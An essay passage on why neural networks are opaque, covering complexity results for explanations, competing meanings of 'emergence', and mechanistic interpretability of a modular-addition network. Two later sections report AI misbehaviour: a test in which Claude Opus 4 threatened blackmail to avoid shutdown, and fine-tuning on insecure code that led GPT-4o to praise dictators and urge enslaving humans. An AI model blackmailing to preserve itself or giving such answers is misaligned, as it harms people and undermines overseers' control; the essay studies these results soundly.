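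A computer with access to the whole calculation could search it for the shortest explanation of an output. Computer scientists have studied how much computation this search takes.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, consider systems that give a yes-or-no answer to a list of yes-or-no inputs. A sufficient reason for an answer is a set of input values that guarantees it whatever the other inputs are, and the smallest such set is the most informative. In their example, a journal automatically rejects every paper that is longer than ten pages and set in type smaller than 11 points. Those two facts are a sufficient reason for rejecting such a paper, regardless of its content.

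For a weighted sum with a threshold, finding a sufficient reason is easy. Suppose a bank accepts applicants when 5a + 3b + 2c is at least 5, and an applicant has a, b and c. The largest weight belongs to a, and even in the worst case, with b and c both missing, the sum is still 5, so a is sufficient. There is no need to try every combination, because the sign of each weight shows the worst case for that input.

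In a neural network, the worst value for one input can depend on the others. In the "exactly one" network with x₁ on and x₂ off, x₁ alone is not a sufficient reason, because switching x₂ on changes the output. Checking this took one attempt, but 50 undecided inputs have more than 10¹⁵ combinations. Barceló and colleagues prove that even checking a proposed reason is hard for neural networks, and that finding the smallest one is probably harder still.

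Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows such a method for the "hard" problems in these proofs, and most experts believe none exists.

These results do not always match how well people understand a system. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also hard for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions and are a standard example of a transparent system. Calculating the exact share of all possible inputs that a system would accept is easy for decision trees, but as hard for weighted sums as for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

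An explanation can also concern the inside of a network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuits, which are subsets of a network's neurons. A sufficient circuit produces the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. In the "exactly one" network, h₁ alone is a sufficient circuit when only x₁ is on, when only x₂ is on, and when both are off, because h₂ is zero in all three cases. An observer who had tried only these cases might conclude that the network counts the inputs that are on. But when both are on, h₁ alone gives 2, while the full network gives 0.

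Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is hard even for a single input, and that the problem belongs to a class believed to be harder when the circuit must work for every input. They think this gap partly explains why circuits that look right in tests are so often wrong elsewhere. The problem remains hard for networks with few layers, and also when the circuit only has to be nearly the smallest, since they rule out five standard kinds of approximation.

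They also find that a computer can quickly meet a weaker request, for a sufficient circuit and one neuron that the circuit cannot do without. The full network gives the right output, and with every neuron removed it presumably doesn't, so if one removes the neurons one at a time, the output must go wrong at some step. The neurons left just before that step form a sufficient circuit, and the neuron removed in that step is indispensable to that circuit. This takes at most one test per neuron. But the circuit may include any number of neurons that contribute nothing, so it may be far too large to serve as an explanation.

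All these proofs concern the worst case. If the usual assumptions about hard problems are right, no fast method works for every network, but the proofs don't settle whether the networks people train are easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a helpful structure, though they think the evidence so far suggests they don't. They also note that some of the hard problems can be translated into a standard logic problem that programs often solve well in practice.

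Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argue in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* that "an intrinsic and irreducible computational hardness remains" even if researchers overcome every other obstacle to understanding circuits. But that work treated networks as general graphs, and Adolfi and colleagues later wrote that it cannot inform the search for circuits in artificial neural networks.

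Even a minimal explanation may not be one that a person can use. For an image, the smallest sufficient reason might be 4,000 scattered pixels. If a computer solved the hard problem of finding them, the doctor would still not know what they had to do with the disease.

### Which properties are enough?

People have blamed opacity on many properties of neural networks, and most networks have several of them at once. To separate their effects, one can start with a system that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree or word-count spam filter, add a single property, and see whether the system becomes opaque.

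| Property | What it means | Enough for prediction opacity? | Enough for learning opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The system has a very large number of weights or rules | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values can vary smoothly instead of being only on or off | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Changes in the output are not always in proportion to changes in the input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | The system uses quantities that nobody has given a meaning | No | No |
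| Incrementality | The system learns from a few examples at a time, in a particular order | No | Yes, unless the order has no effect on the result |

A decision tree with a million questions is too large for anyone to take in, though a person could still explain how a given question got into it. Continuity doesn't make a tree hard to follow when it asks whether a patient is taller than 1.80 metres. Nonlinearity is familiar from income tax, where the rate changes at a threshold. A tree also remains easy to follow with instrumentality, as when it asks about a quantity calculated from two others, such as mass from volume and density. With incrementality, even a simple weighted sum can end up with different weights when the same examples arrive in a different order. The finished sum is as readable as before, but explaining how the examples led to it would require the whole history of the training.

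By this test, size makes a system's predictions opaque. One of the small networks above has inputs that interact, another stores three features in two neurons, and two agree on every record for different reasons, yet an observer can understand all of them in a few minutes. These properties become serious obstacles to understanding in a network with billions of weights.

Two systems of the same size can differ greatly in how easy they are to understand. In a spam filter with a million weights, each word contributes the same amount whatever the other words are, so an observer can look up a single word and learn its effect. In a neural network of that size, a word's effect may depend on all the others, and testing one property at a time will miss such combinations.

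The judgment about instrumentality also depends on the example. Mass already has a name and a place in physics, but h₁ in the invented tumour network has neither. This lack of meaning makes it hard to explain why such a quantity should predict cancer, even in a network with two neurons.

### If the mechanism is known

Some critics reply that there is nothing here to explain, because engineers know how these systems work. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) applies this argument to a test of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's language model. The testers asked the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it e-mails showing that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was cheating on his spouse. In 84% of cases, the model produced text that threatened blackmail. Salvaggio sees no mystery in this, because the testers had left the model only two options, blackmail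 or accepting the shutdown, and it continued the text according to statistical patterns in language.

This partly explains the result, since anyone who knows that language models continue texts in likely ways could have guessed that such a prompt would produce some threats. But the same explanation would have fitted a result of 20% equally well, and it does not identify which details in the e-mails mattered. Salvaggio concedes that it "remains opaque" how a model infers specific correlations from its training data. He mainly objects to how companies use the phrase "black box", which is a separate complaint.

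Hill's objection in Communications of the ACM is more fundamental, because it concerns what would count as understanding. Hill sees no reason why a network that recognises dogs should have a neuron for a wet nose. People may not use the features they mention, and might instead recognise a dog by its gait or the tilt of its head. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile, melancholy and phlegm, and it would be astonishing if a network used those categories. Hill concludes that the search for neurons with familiar meanings is misguided.

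Hill is probably right about wet noses, and superposition is a further reason not to expect one neuron for each familiar feature. But an explanation can use new concepts. For example, "the total dose should be close to one" is not a traditional medical concept, but a doctor could learn it in a moment and use it to predict what the network will do with half doses. Observers of a large network lack any description, in old or new concepts, that is short enough to use in this way.

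The word "mechanism" covers both the general method and the particular rule that results from it. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The two drug networks show why knowing the general method is not enough. An engineer may know exactly how such networks calculate and how training adjusts them, and may also have all the patients' records. All of this is the same for both networks, so the engineer cannot tell from it which one will recommend half a dose of each drug. In a network with two neurons, the engineer can find out by reading the weights.

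## What "emergence" means, and whether an opaque pattern is emergent

People who cannot read a large network's weights sometimes conclude that its patterns are emergent. The word suggests that a whole has a property its parts do not account for, and it can make a lack of reasons look like a discovery. Put plainly, the argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can follow the calculation.
2. Nobody can explain what nobody can follow.
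3. Whatever nobody can explain from its parts is emergent.
4. So the pattern belongs to a new order of things, and people must accept it as they find it.

Researchers use "emergent" in at least five senses. The argument works only if the same sense makes step 3 true and supports the conclusion.

### Strong emergence and natural piety

In the strongest sense, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could derive it from the parts even in principle. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) examines a version by the philosopher Timothy O'Connor, in which the property depends on the parts, so two wholes with the same parts in the same arrangement would both have it. But the property also affects the parts directly, in addition to the effects they have on one another. If pain were strongly emergent, it would change what neurons do, and no law about neurons alone would predict the change.

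Samuel Alexander, a British philosopher who wrote about emergence in the 1920s, held that people should accept emergent qualities with "natural piety", as facts that have no explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, credit the phrase to Morgan, another defender of emergence, and object that belief in absolute unpredictability encourages a resignation that stifles research. Natural piety would still be a sensible attitude toward a strongly emergent property, because there would be no derivation to look for.

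It is doubtful whether any strongly emergent properties exist. Bedau finds strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". He notes that philosophers who thought it useful to science kept citing the same papers by Polanyi and Sperry, most of which were then about 25 years old.

A trained network is a particularly poor candidate for strong emergence. Its output for a scan follows from the weights and the scan by arithmetic, and anyone who repeats the arithmetic gets the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. If the pattern as a whole also affected the neurons, the repeated calculation would not match the network's output. A chatbot usually picks each token partly at random, but anyone who also knows which random number the computer drew can derive the token.

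### Weak emergence and the Game of Life

Bedau himself proposes a milder definition: a property is weakly emergent if it follows from the parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but can be derived only by simulation. Simulation here means applying the rules step by step until the property appears.

His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It has no players and runs on an endless grid of cells, each alive or dead. All the cells update at the same time at each step. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

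Some patterns are easy to work out. In a row of three living cells, the middle cell has two living neighbours and survives, while the end cells have one each and die. The dead cells directly above and below the middle have three living neighbours each and come alive. The row becomes a column, and the next step turns it back into a row.

The R pentomino has five living cells. Three form a column, a fourth sits to the right of the top cell, and a fifth to the left of the middle one. The first step is easy to work out. The middle cell has four living neighbours and dies, and two dead cells come alive, leaving six living cells. But this pattern doesn't soon repeat. It spreads irregularly and throws off gliders, small groups of cells that travel across the grid. Nobody knew how to tell from the starting cells whether it would grow for ever, so people ran it to find out. Bedau reports that it settles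 after 1,103 steps into a stable arrangement that fits into a region of 51 by 109 cells.

Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* contrasts this with a grid on which living cells never die and a dead cell comes alive as soon as it has a living neighbour. A single living cell on this grid grows into a square whose sides lengthen by two cells at each step. After 1,103 steps the square has 2,207² = 4,870,849 living cells. Anyone can calculate this number without running the grid, so it is not weakly emergent.

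A result can be weakly emergent even if people can predict it from experience. Bedau describes a variant of Life in which a living cell needs exactly three living neighbours to survive. All its patterns soon shrink to a few groups of cells that stand still or blink. Anyone who has watched enough runs can predict this, but they have learned it by observation rather than derived it from the rule. Similarly, developers who have tested a network on 10,000 scans can predict how often it will be right on similar scans without deriving anything from its weights.

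Bedau counts a pattern as weakly emergent only if no shorter derivation exists, whether or not anyone has found one. If someone found a shorter derivation of the R pentomino's fate, that fate would turn out never to have been weakly emergent. Bedau admits he knows of no proof that this cannot happen. Patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so no single method can tell for every starting pattern whether it will settle, but this does not rule out a method that works for the R pentomino.

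### Is every output of a network weakly emergent?

Some outputs are clearly not emergent. For the network that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on, an observer can give the answer without calculating h₁ or h₂. For the network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its 30 inputs are on, the observer only needs to count the inputs that are on.

Nobody knows such a shortcut for Sybil's risk scores. Opacity depends on what an observer knows, so the scores could be opaque even if a shortcut exists, but they would not then be weakly emergent. Failing to find a shortcut is some evidence of weak emergence, but not proof, and Bedau has the same kind of evidence for the R pentomino.

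Bedau's definition is meant for systems that develop over time, where looking further ahead takes more work. An image network passes a scan through a fixed number of layers and stops. One could treat the layers as moments in time, but the definition applies more naturally to training, or to a language model writing a long answer, where each token affects the next. Even training sometimes has a shortcut. In the earlier example with two weights, one could calculate the final values from a² − b² without running the training.

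If the lack of a known shortcut is good enough evidence, though, then nearly every output of a large network is weakly emergent, including its mistakes. Bedau accepts this breadth. He considers weak emergence the rule in complex systems, and grants that even a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent relative to its molecules. But if a network's correct diagnoses and its mistakes are emergent in the same sense, calling a pattern emergent is no reason to respect it.

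Bedau's later paper identifies weak emergence with what the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no computation can find its outcome in an essentially simpler way than going through the process itself. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, examines several ways of making this definition precise and concludes that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence.

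One reading relies on the proof that no single method can tell for every computation whether it will ever stop. There could still be many methods that each work for a broad range of cases. Another reading compares how fast the work grows as a process gets longer. Suppose a single bacterium and all its descendants divide once per generation. Counting the new bacteria one at a time takes 1,023 additions for ten generations, while doubling the total takes only ten steps. But growth rates only show which method is faster in the long run. In one of Tabatabaei Ghomi's comparisons, the method with the worse growth rate is faster until about the tenth generation.

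On a third reading, predicting the outcome is one of the "hard" problems of computer science, like finding the smallest sufficient reason for a network's answer. The difficulty concerns exact solutions, and people routinely find approximate solutions to many hard problems, such as seating wedding guests with their friends and away from their enemies. Irreducibility can also disappear at a coarser scale. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whose work Tabatabaei Ghomi cites, merged neighbouring cells of some irreducible grids into larger cells and got patterns that simple rules could predict.

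All these readings rule out only predictions that cover every case, extend over unlimited time or are perfectly precise, and no science predicts anything that well. A forecast of 14.5°C is a good one if the temperature turns out to be 14°C. Tabatabaei Ghomi concludes that defenders of computational emergence face a dilemma. If they count only perfect prediction as prediction, every physical system is emergent and the word no longer distinguishes some systems from others. If they accept ordinary prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that a system is unpredictable.

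I think Bedau's definition can still describe exact derivations. But even if only the full calculation gives the exact output, it doesn't follow that nobody can predict the output. If a simple rule agreed with a network's diagnosis for 95 patients in 100, it would predict the network well, even if it never gave the network's exact probability.

### Emergent relative to a theory

Hempel and Oppenheim define emergence relative to what people know. They call a property emergent relative to a theory, a way of dividing the whole into parts, and a list of those parts' attributes. The property is emergent if nobody can use the theory to deduce it from those attributes.

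Whether a property is emergent can change with the choice of parts, the list of attributes, or the theory. The volume of a wall equals the total volume of its bricks, but not the total volume of its molecules. Two 1.5-volt batteries supply 3 volts when connected end to end and 1.5 volts when connected side by side, so the total voltage is emergent if the list of attributes leaves out the wiring. An electric current between copper and zinc in acid is emergent relative to a theory that contains no laws about batteries.

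The list of attributes must also exclude trivial ones. Kurt Grelling, whose ideas Hempel and Oppenheim developed, pointed out that hydrogen has the property of forming a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. If that counted as an attribute of hydrogen, the transparency of water would follow from it, and nothing could be emergent.

Some emergentists replied that nobody could have predicted certain properties before seeing them for the first time. Hempel and Oppenheim answer with the example of the chemist Mendeleev, who in 1871 used regularities among the known elements to predict a new one, germanium, and several of its properties. Chemists discovered it in 1886. For Hempel and Oppenheim, whether a property is emergent depends on what is known at the time, so it may stop being emergent as knowledge grows.

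This definition gives two answers for Sybil, because what the system computed and why the calculation works are separate questions. If the parts are the neurons, the attributes are their weights and connections, and the theory is arithmetic, then the score for a scan is not emergent, because a computer deduces it every time. If the attributes are the ones a radiologist would list and the theory is present-day medicine, then the score's success in predicting cancer may well be emergent.

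Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that Hempel and Oppenheim were too hopeful. The more basic sciences have advanced greatly but still cannot explain many phenomena in biology and economics. The persistence of these gaps calls for an explanation, and some may never close. But nobody can tell which ones from what is unexplained today, and researchers have had little time to explain a network trained last year.

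### Emergence as a simpler description

In the study of complex systems, emergence often means nearly the opposite. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) say that emergence requires a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts what it does. A molecular account of flowing water has to track the position and momentum of every molecule, while fluid dynamics can ignore the molecules and use a few bulk quantities, such as pressure. Krakauer and colleagues call these quantities "coarse-grained", meaning that each one stands for many details.

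Every four steps, a glider returns to the same shape one cell further along the diagonal, so after 400 steps it will have moved 100 cells diagonally if nothing gets in its way. The short description "a glider moving diagonally" replaces hundreds of calculations, which makes the glider a good example of emergence in the complexity-science sense but also means that its position is not weakly emergent. By contrast, as far as anyone knows, no simpler description predicts the R pentomino's figure of 1,103 steps, and it can be found only by running the pattern.

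The two drug networks also have a short description, "exactly one is on", which predicts their outputs for whole doses without using their weights. It fails for half doses, where the two networks disagree and predicting their outputs requires the weights. A higher-level description may therefore hold only over a limited range and fail in new cases.

Krakauer and colleagues would require evidence of emergence in a language model to go beyond good performance. Researchers would have to find coarse-grained quantities inside the network and show that they account for its behaviour. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that its internal states represent the position on the board, which would be a compact account of the data. But a later study describes the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", or rules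 of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the network uses the representation to choose moves, and they leave open whether this is emergence.

They are also cautious because training puts so much into a model. Water molecules form a vortex without anyone adjusting them one by one, whereas training adjusts every weight of a language model, using text that already contains a great deal of human knowledge. A model could succeed by matching the details of that text with just as many details of its own, without forming any simpler description. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that emergent, however impressive the results.

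### Abilities that appear with size

Many language model researchers use yet another definition, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The version that Krakauer and colleagues quote adds that nobody can predict such abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

When developers train models with more weights, more text and more computation together, the average loss in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve. Emergence is surprising because scores on a particular task can look much less smooth. In a test of three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

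Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in 2023 that such jumps may come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and mistakes in different tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Exact ten-token answers |
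|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

The first improvement raises accuracy per token by 0.3 but the share of exact answers by only 11 percentage points. The next improvement is half as large and adds 49 points. On a test with 200 questions, the weakest model would have an 82% chance of getting none right, so it would probably seem to lack the ability, although a graph of accuracy per token would show it halfway to perfect accuracy.

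The addition scores look less dramatic after a similar correction. If an answer has three digits and mistakes are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. The model sizes are also unevenly spaced, with about one doubling between the first two and nearly four between the last two. For each doubling, the share of exact answers rises by about 6 points between the first two models and by 19 between the last two, while the accuracy per digit rises by about 19 points and then by 13. This is a rough estimate, because some sums have four digits and carrying links the mistakes. Still, these three scores are not evidence of a sudden change inside the models.

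One reply is that the jump matters whatever its cause, since a person who needs the right total has little use for an answer with one wrong digit. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, similarly argues that choosing a different measure doesn't change the fact that a model has acquired an ability. This is true, but Schaeffer and colleagues can accept it, because they only dispute that the change is abrupt and unpredictable.

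Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2025), whose work Havlík reports, reply more directly. They compared models by their loss on the training task instead of their size. On certain tasks, models performed no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained when the researchers used continuous measures. If this result holds up, scoring cannot explain every jump. Some abilities would also be easier to predict, although researchers would presumably learn a task's threshold only after some model had crossed it.

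Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation. They suggest that the supposedly emergent abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (the use of examples given in the prompt). Havlík answers that the prompt is part of the system. At the level of single neurons, nothing separates an example from the question that follows it, so he sees no reason to credit the ability to the prompt rather than the model. He seems right about where the ability lies. But if larger models are predictably better at using examples, as Krakauer and colleagues summarise the argument, the ability would still be less surprising.

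The dispute was unresolved in 2025. A survey by Berti and colleagues that year covered around 100 papers, most of which equated emergence with abilities appearing suddenly as models or data grow. In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues found it unclear whether the jumps are real. They also doubt the comparison with water freezing, because temperature is a single quantity, while "scale" combines billions of interdependent weights and a vast body of text. They and Havlík agree that performance curves cannot settle the dispute and that researchers need to know what changes inside a network.

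Scaling emergence is not necessarily connected with opacity. A network with one hidden neuron cannot detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on, whatever its weights. As the neuron's weighted sum grows, the output can only rise or only fall, but the task requires it to do both. A network with two hidden neurons can do the task easily. The ability is absent in the smaller network and present in the larger one, for a reason that is easy to explain.

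### Havlík's case for genuine emergence

Havlík defends the emergence of language models' abilities without relying on jumps in performance as models grow. He points out that if developers had only ever built very large models, nobody would have seen that small ones lack these abilities, but the abilities would still have arisen. He argues that emergence depends on how a network works inside.

Each neuron performs a simple, well-understood operation. The ability to recognise a cat is spread across the weights and does not belong to any single neuron or layer. The neurons' threshold-like functions make the effect of each neuron depend on the others, so the ability is not a sum of separate contributions. Without those functions, the hidden layers would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could no longer learn complicated patterns.

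Training is also extremely sensitive to small changes. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could have as much effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. He compares this with the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones. Nobody can calculate from the neurons and the data which abilities a model will acquire, or trace an ability back to the neurons or examples responsible for it. Developers have to train the model to find out, just as people had to run the R pentomino. Some networks begin to handle new cases long after they have memorised their examples, which researchers call grokking.

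Havlík sees nothing magical in this, because he thinks the rest of nature works the same way. Physicists had laws connecting the pressure, volume and temperature of gases before they could explain them in terms of molecules. Some philosophers still doubt that the explanation is complete, because it relies on approximations and on quantities measured in experiments at the higher level. If one of the most famous reductions in science has such gaps, it is unreasonable to expect a full reduction of a language model. Havlík also thinks a more detailed account of each neuron would not help, because nobody could deduce from it how the whole network generalises.

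This is a strong case that many trained abilities are weakly emergent, stronger than any argument from performance curves, though Havlík writes only that Bedau's principle "might apply" to neural networks. The sensitivity of training shows that the exact weights are hard to derive, but an ability may be less sensitive than the weights. If networks with very different starting weights all learn to recognise cats, the result resembles the variant of Life in which every pattern shrinks, in that the details vary but the general outcome is easy to predict from experience.

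His argument that the ability belongs to the whole proves less. Bedau calls a property nominally emergent if the whole has it and the parts are not the kind of thing that could have it. A circle's roundness is nominally emergent, because a single point cannot be round. Yet anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can work out that they form a circle.

Weak emergence does not support Havlík's further claim that emergent phenomena in general have the status of "brute empirical facts" and form a new order with its own laws. Bedau's weakly emergent properties consist of nothing more than their parts in a certain arrangement, and the parts' causal powers explain theirs. Such a property is not brute, because it follows from its parts, even if deriving it takes a long calculation. The example of gases does not support the claim either. Molecules explain a great deal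 about a gas, even if they leave something unexplained, and Hempel and Oppenheim use the same example to illustrate successful explanation.

### Where the argument changes its meaning

In step 1 of the argument, "cannot" refers to human limits. A person would need thousands of years to check the calculation behind one token from a large language model, but a computer goes through it all in a moment.

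Step 2, the claim that nobody can explain a result if nobody can follow the calculation behind it, is false. In Beisbart's climate example, a scientist can explain the result of a simulation that nobody could check step by step. Following a calculation also doesn't guarantee an explanation, as h₁ in the tumour network showed. At most, steps 1 and 2 show that we can't explain an opaque network's results in one common way, by following the calculation, and that for many networks nobody has yet found another way.

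Step 3 turns this into emergence, and here "cannot" could mean several things:

| Sense of "emergent" | What makes something emergent | Does a large network's pattern qualify? | Must people accept it without explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | No derivation from the parts exists | No | Yes |
| Weak | The only derivation is to run the steps | Probably, in many cases | No, because the steps produce it |
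| Theory-relative | Present theories do not yield it | Often, relative to theories of the subject | No, because theories change |
| Complexity-science | A simpler description predicts it | Only if there is such a description | No, because the description helps explain it |
| Scaling | Smaller models lack it | Some abilities do | No, because size says nothing about explanation |

The conclusion that people must accept the pattern as they find it follows only if the pattern is strongly emergent, and a pattern produced by a network's calculation is not. The argument seems persuasive because "emergent" can mean "not yet explained" in step 3 and "beyond explanation" in step 4. *Computational and Conceptual Emergence* (2022) helps to separate the two meanings by classing weak emergence as inferential, which concerns what can be inferred from what, and treating ontological emergence, which concerns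 what exists, as a different category.

A defender could drop the claim about a new order and say only that people should accept the pattern for now, because it is there and nobody can explain it. That is reasonable if accepting the pattern means recording the correlation. But the reason for accepting it is then the evidence that the correlation holds, and calling the pattern "emergent" doesn't add to that evidence.

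Readers can also mistake the theory-relative sense of "emergent" for the complexity-science sense. Suppose researchers find the network with 30 inputs and don't know its rule. They learn nothing from testing the inputs singly and in pairs, so they call its behaviour emergent, which is correct relative to what they know. Then one of them notices that the output is 1 exactly when an odd number of inputs are on. The behaviour is no longer emergent relative to their theories, but they now have a short description that predicts every output without using the network's weights, which is what Krakauer and colleagues look for. The network hasn't changed. The researchers first called it emergent because they had no explanation, and they needed one before they could use the word in the complexity-science sense.

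## How far the missing reasoning can be recovered

An explanation of a network has to do more than fit its outputs. For whole doses, two explanations fit the outputs of the two drug networks equally well. One is that the network counts the drugs and subtracts a penalty for taking both, and the other is that it measures how far apart the two doses are.

An engineer can distinguish between these explanations by interfering with the calculation, for instance by forcing h₂ to zero and letting the rest run as usual. If the network counts drugs and subtracts a penalty, patients on one drug should keep their output of 1, and patients on both should go from 0 to 2. If it measures a difference, with one neuron for each direction, patients who take only the second drug should fall from 1 to 0, and nobody else's output should change. The original drug network shows the first result, and the later one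 shows the second.

Researchers call such a change an intervention, and the removal of a part an ablation. Both are standard tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks reach their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations in this field to be causal, meaning that they imply how changing a given part would affect the output, and falsifiable, meaning that an experiment could prove them wrong.

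### A network that adds on a circle

One of the most complete recoveries concerns addition that wraps round, as hours do on a clock. In addition modulo 113, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of each table of such operations and held back the rest as a test. The networks received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. On division modulo 97, with half of the table for training, a network got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It made almost no progress on the other half until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of that half right. Power and colleagues named this late jump grokking. It did not happen for the operation x³ + xy² + y, where the networks only memorised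 their examples in the time allowed, even with 95% of the table for training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network behind chatbots, to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training. After about 10,000 passes through those pairs, the network's accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. They then worked out from its weights how it adds.

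The method is easier to follow modulo 5. The numbers 0 to 4 are spaced evenly round a circle, 72° apart. Adding 3 and 4 means turning through 216° and then another 288°. The total of 504° is one full turn plus 144°, which is the position of 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

A network cannot turn anything, but it can multiply and add. It stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle, which are −0.81 and −0.59 for 3, and 0.31 and −0.95 for 4. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the total angle:

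cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144°. To read off the answer, the network gives each possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle between c and the total. The score is 1 if they coincide and lower otherwise. The network also does this with several waves at once, which differ in how far each number turns the circle. With one wave of 72° per number and another of 144°, the scores for 3 + 4 are:

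| Possible answer | 72° wave | 144° wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The right answer is the only one at which all the waves peak. This matters more with 113 numbers, because any single wave then gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998, when the right answer scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five waves, which go round the circle 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as the numbers run from 0 to 113. On the wave with 14 turns, an answer that is 8 too high scores almost the same as the right one, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of the 113 that make a full turn. If all five waves count equally, that wrong answer scores 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

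Some of the evidence for this account is descriptive. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 each follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one wave, which accounts for over 85% of their variation. A weighted sum of the five waves accounts for 95% of the variation in the final scores. A network could show these regularities and still depend on something else, so Nanda and colleagues also altered the network. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Deleting any of the five waves from the scores raised the loss significantly, but deleting everything except the five waves lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions (a sine and a cosine for each wave) through which the neurons affect the answer raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

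Once they understood the finished algorithm, Nanda and colleagues used it to study the sudden jump. They took versions of the network from different points in training and measured how well each did with only the five waves, and how much worse it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples and the five waves played no part. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary losses on the training and test pairs stayed flat, but removing the waves did more and more damage on the training pairs, because the network was gradually replacing memorisation with the addition algorithm. The test loss fell suddenly only after that, between 9,400 and 14,000 passes.

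The delay comes from weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight a little at each step. The circle method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does. Once the network had fully learned the method, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been spoiling its answers to new pairs. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

The change behind the jump was therefore gradual, but nobody could have plotted these measurements in advance, because they use the five waves of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say they still cannot predict when a jump will come. Their method also removes more of the prediction opacity than of the learning opacity, since it does not explain why this network uses a wave with 14 turns and not one with 15.

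Other networks learn the same task in related but not always identical ways. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers had found that different training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms.

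Nanda and colleagues did much of the analysis by hand, on a tiny network with a single task. They also knew that the task was addition, so they could look for a way of computing it and recognise one when they found it. Few observers have that advantage, and nobody knows what to look for in the case of h₁ in the tumour network.

### Harmful answers after training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. All 6,000 examples were requests for computer code, answered with code that contained a security flaw. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers praised dictators, recommended crimes or called for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned if its behaviour conflicts with what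 people want from it, and "emergent" here means roughly that no available theory had led anyone to expect the result.

The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. It was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is the better estimate of how often the model goes wrong on questions of this kind. Another language model judged the answers in both cases.

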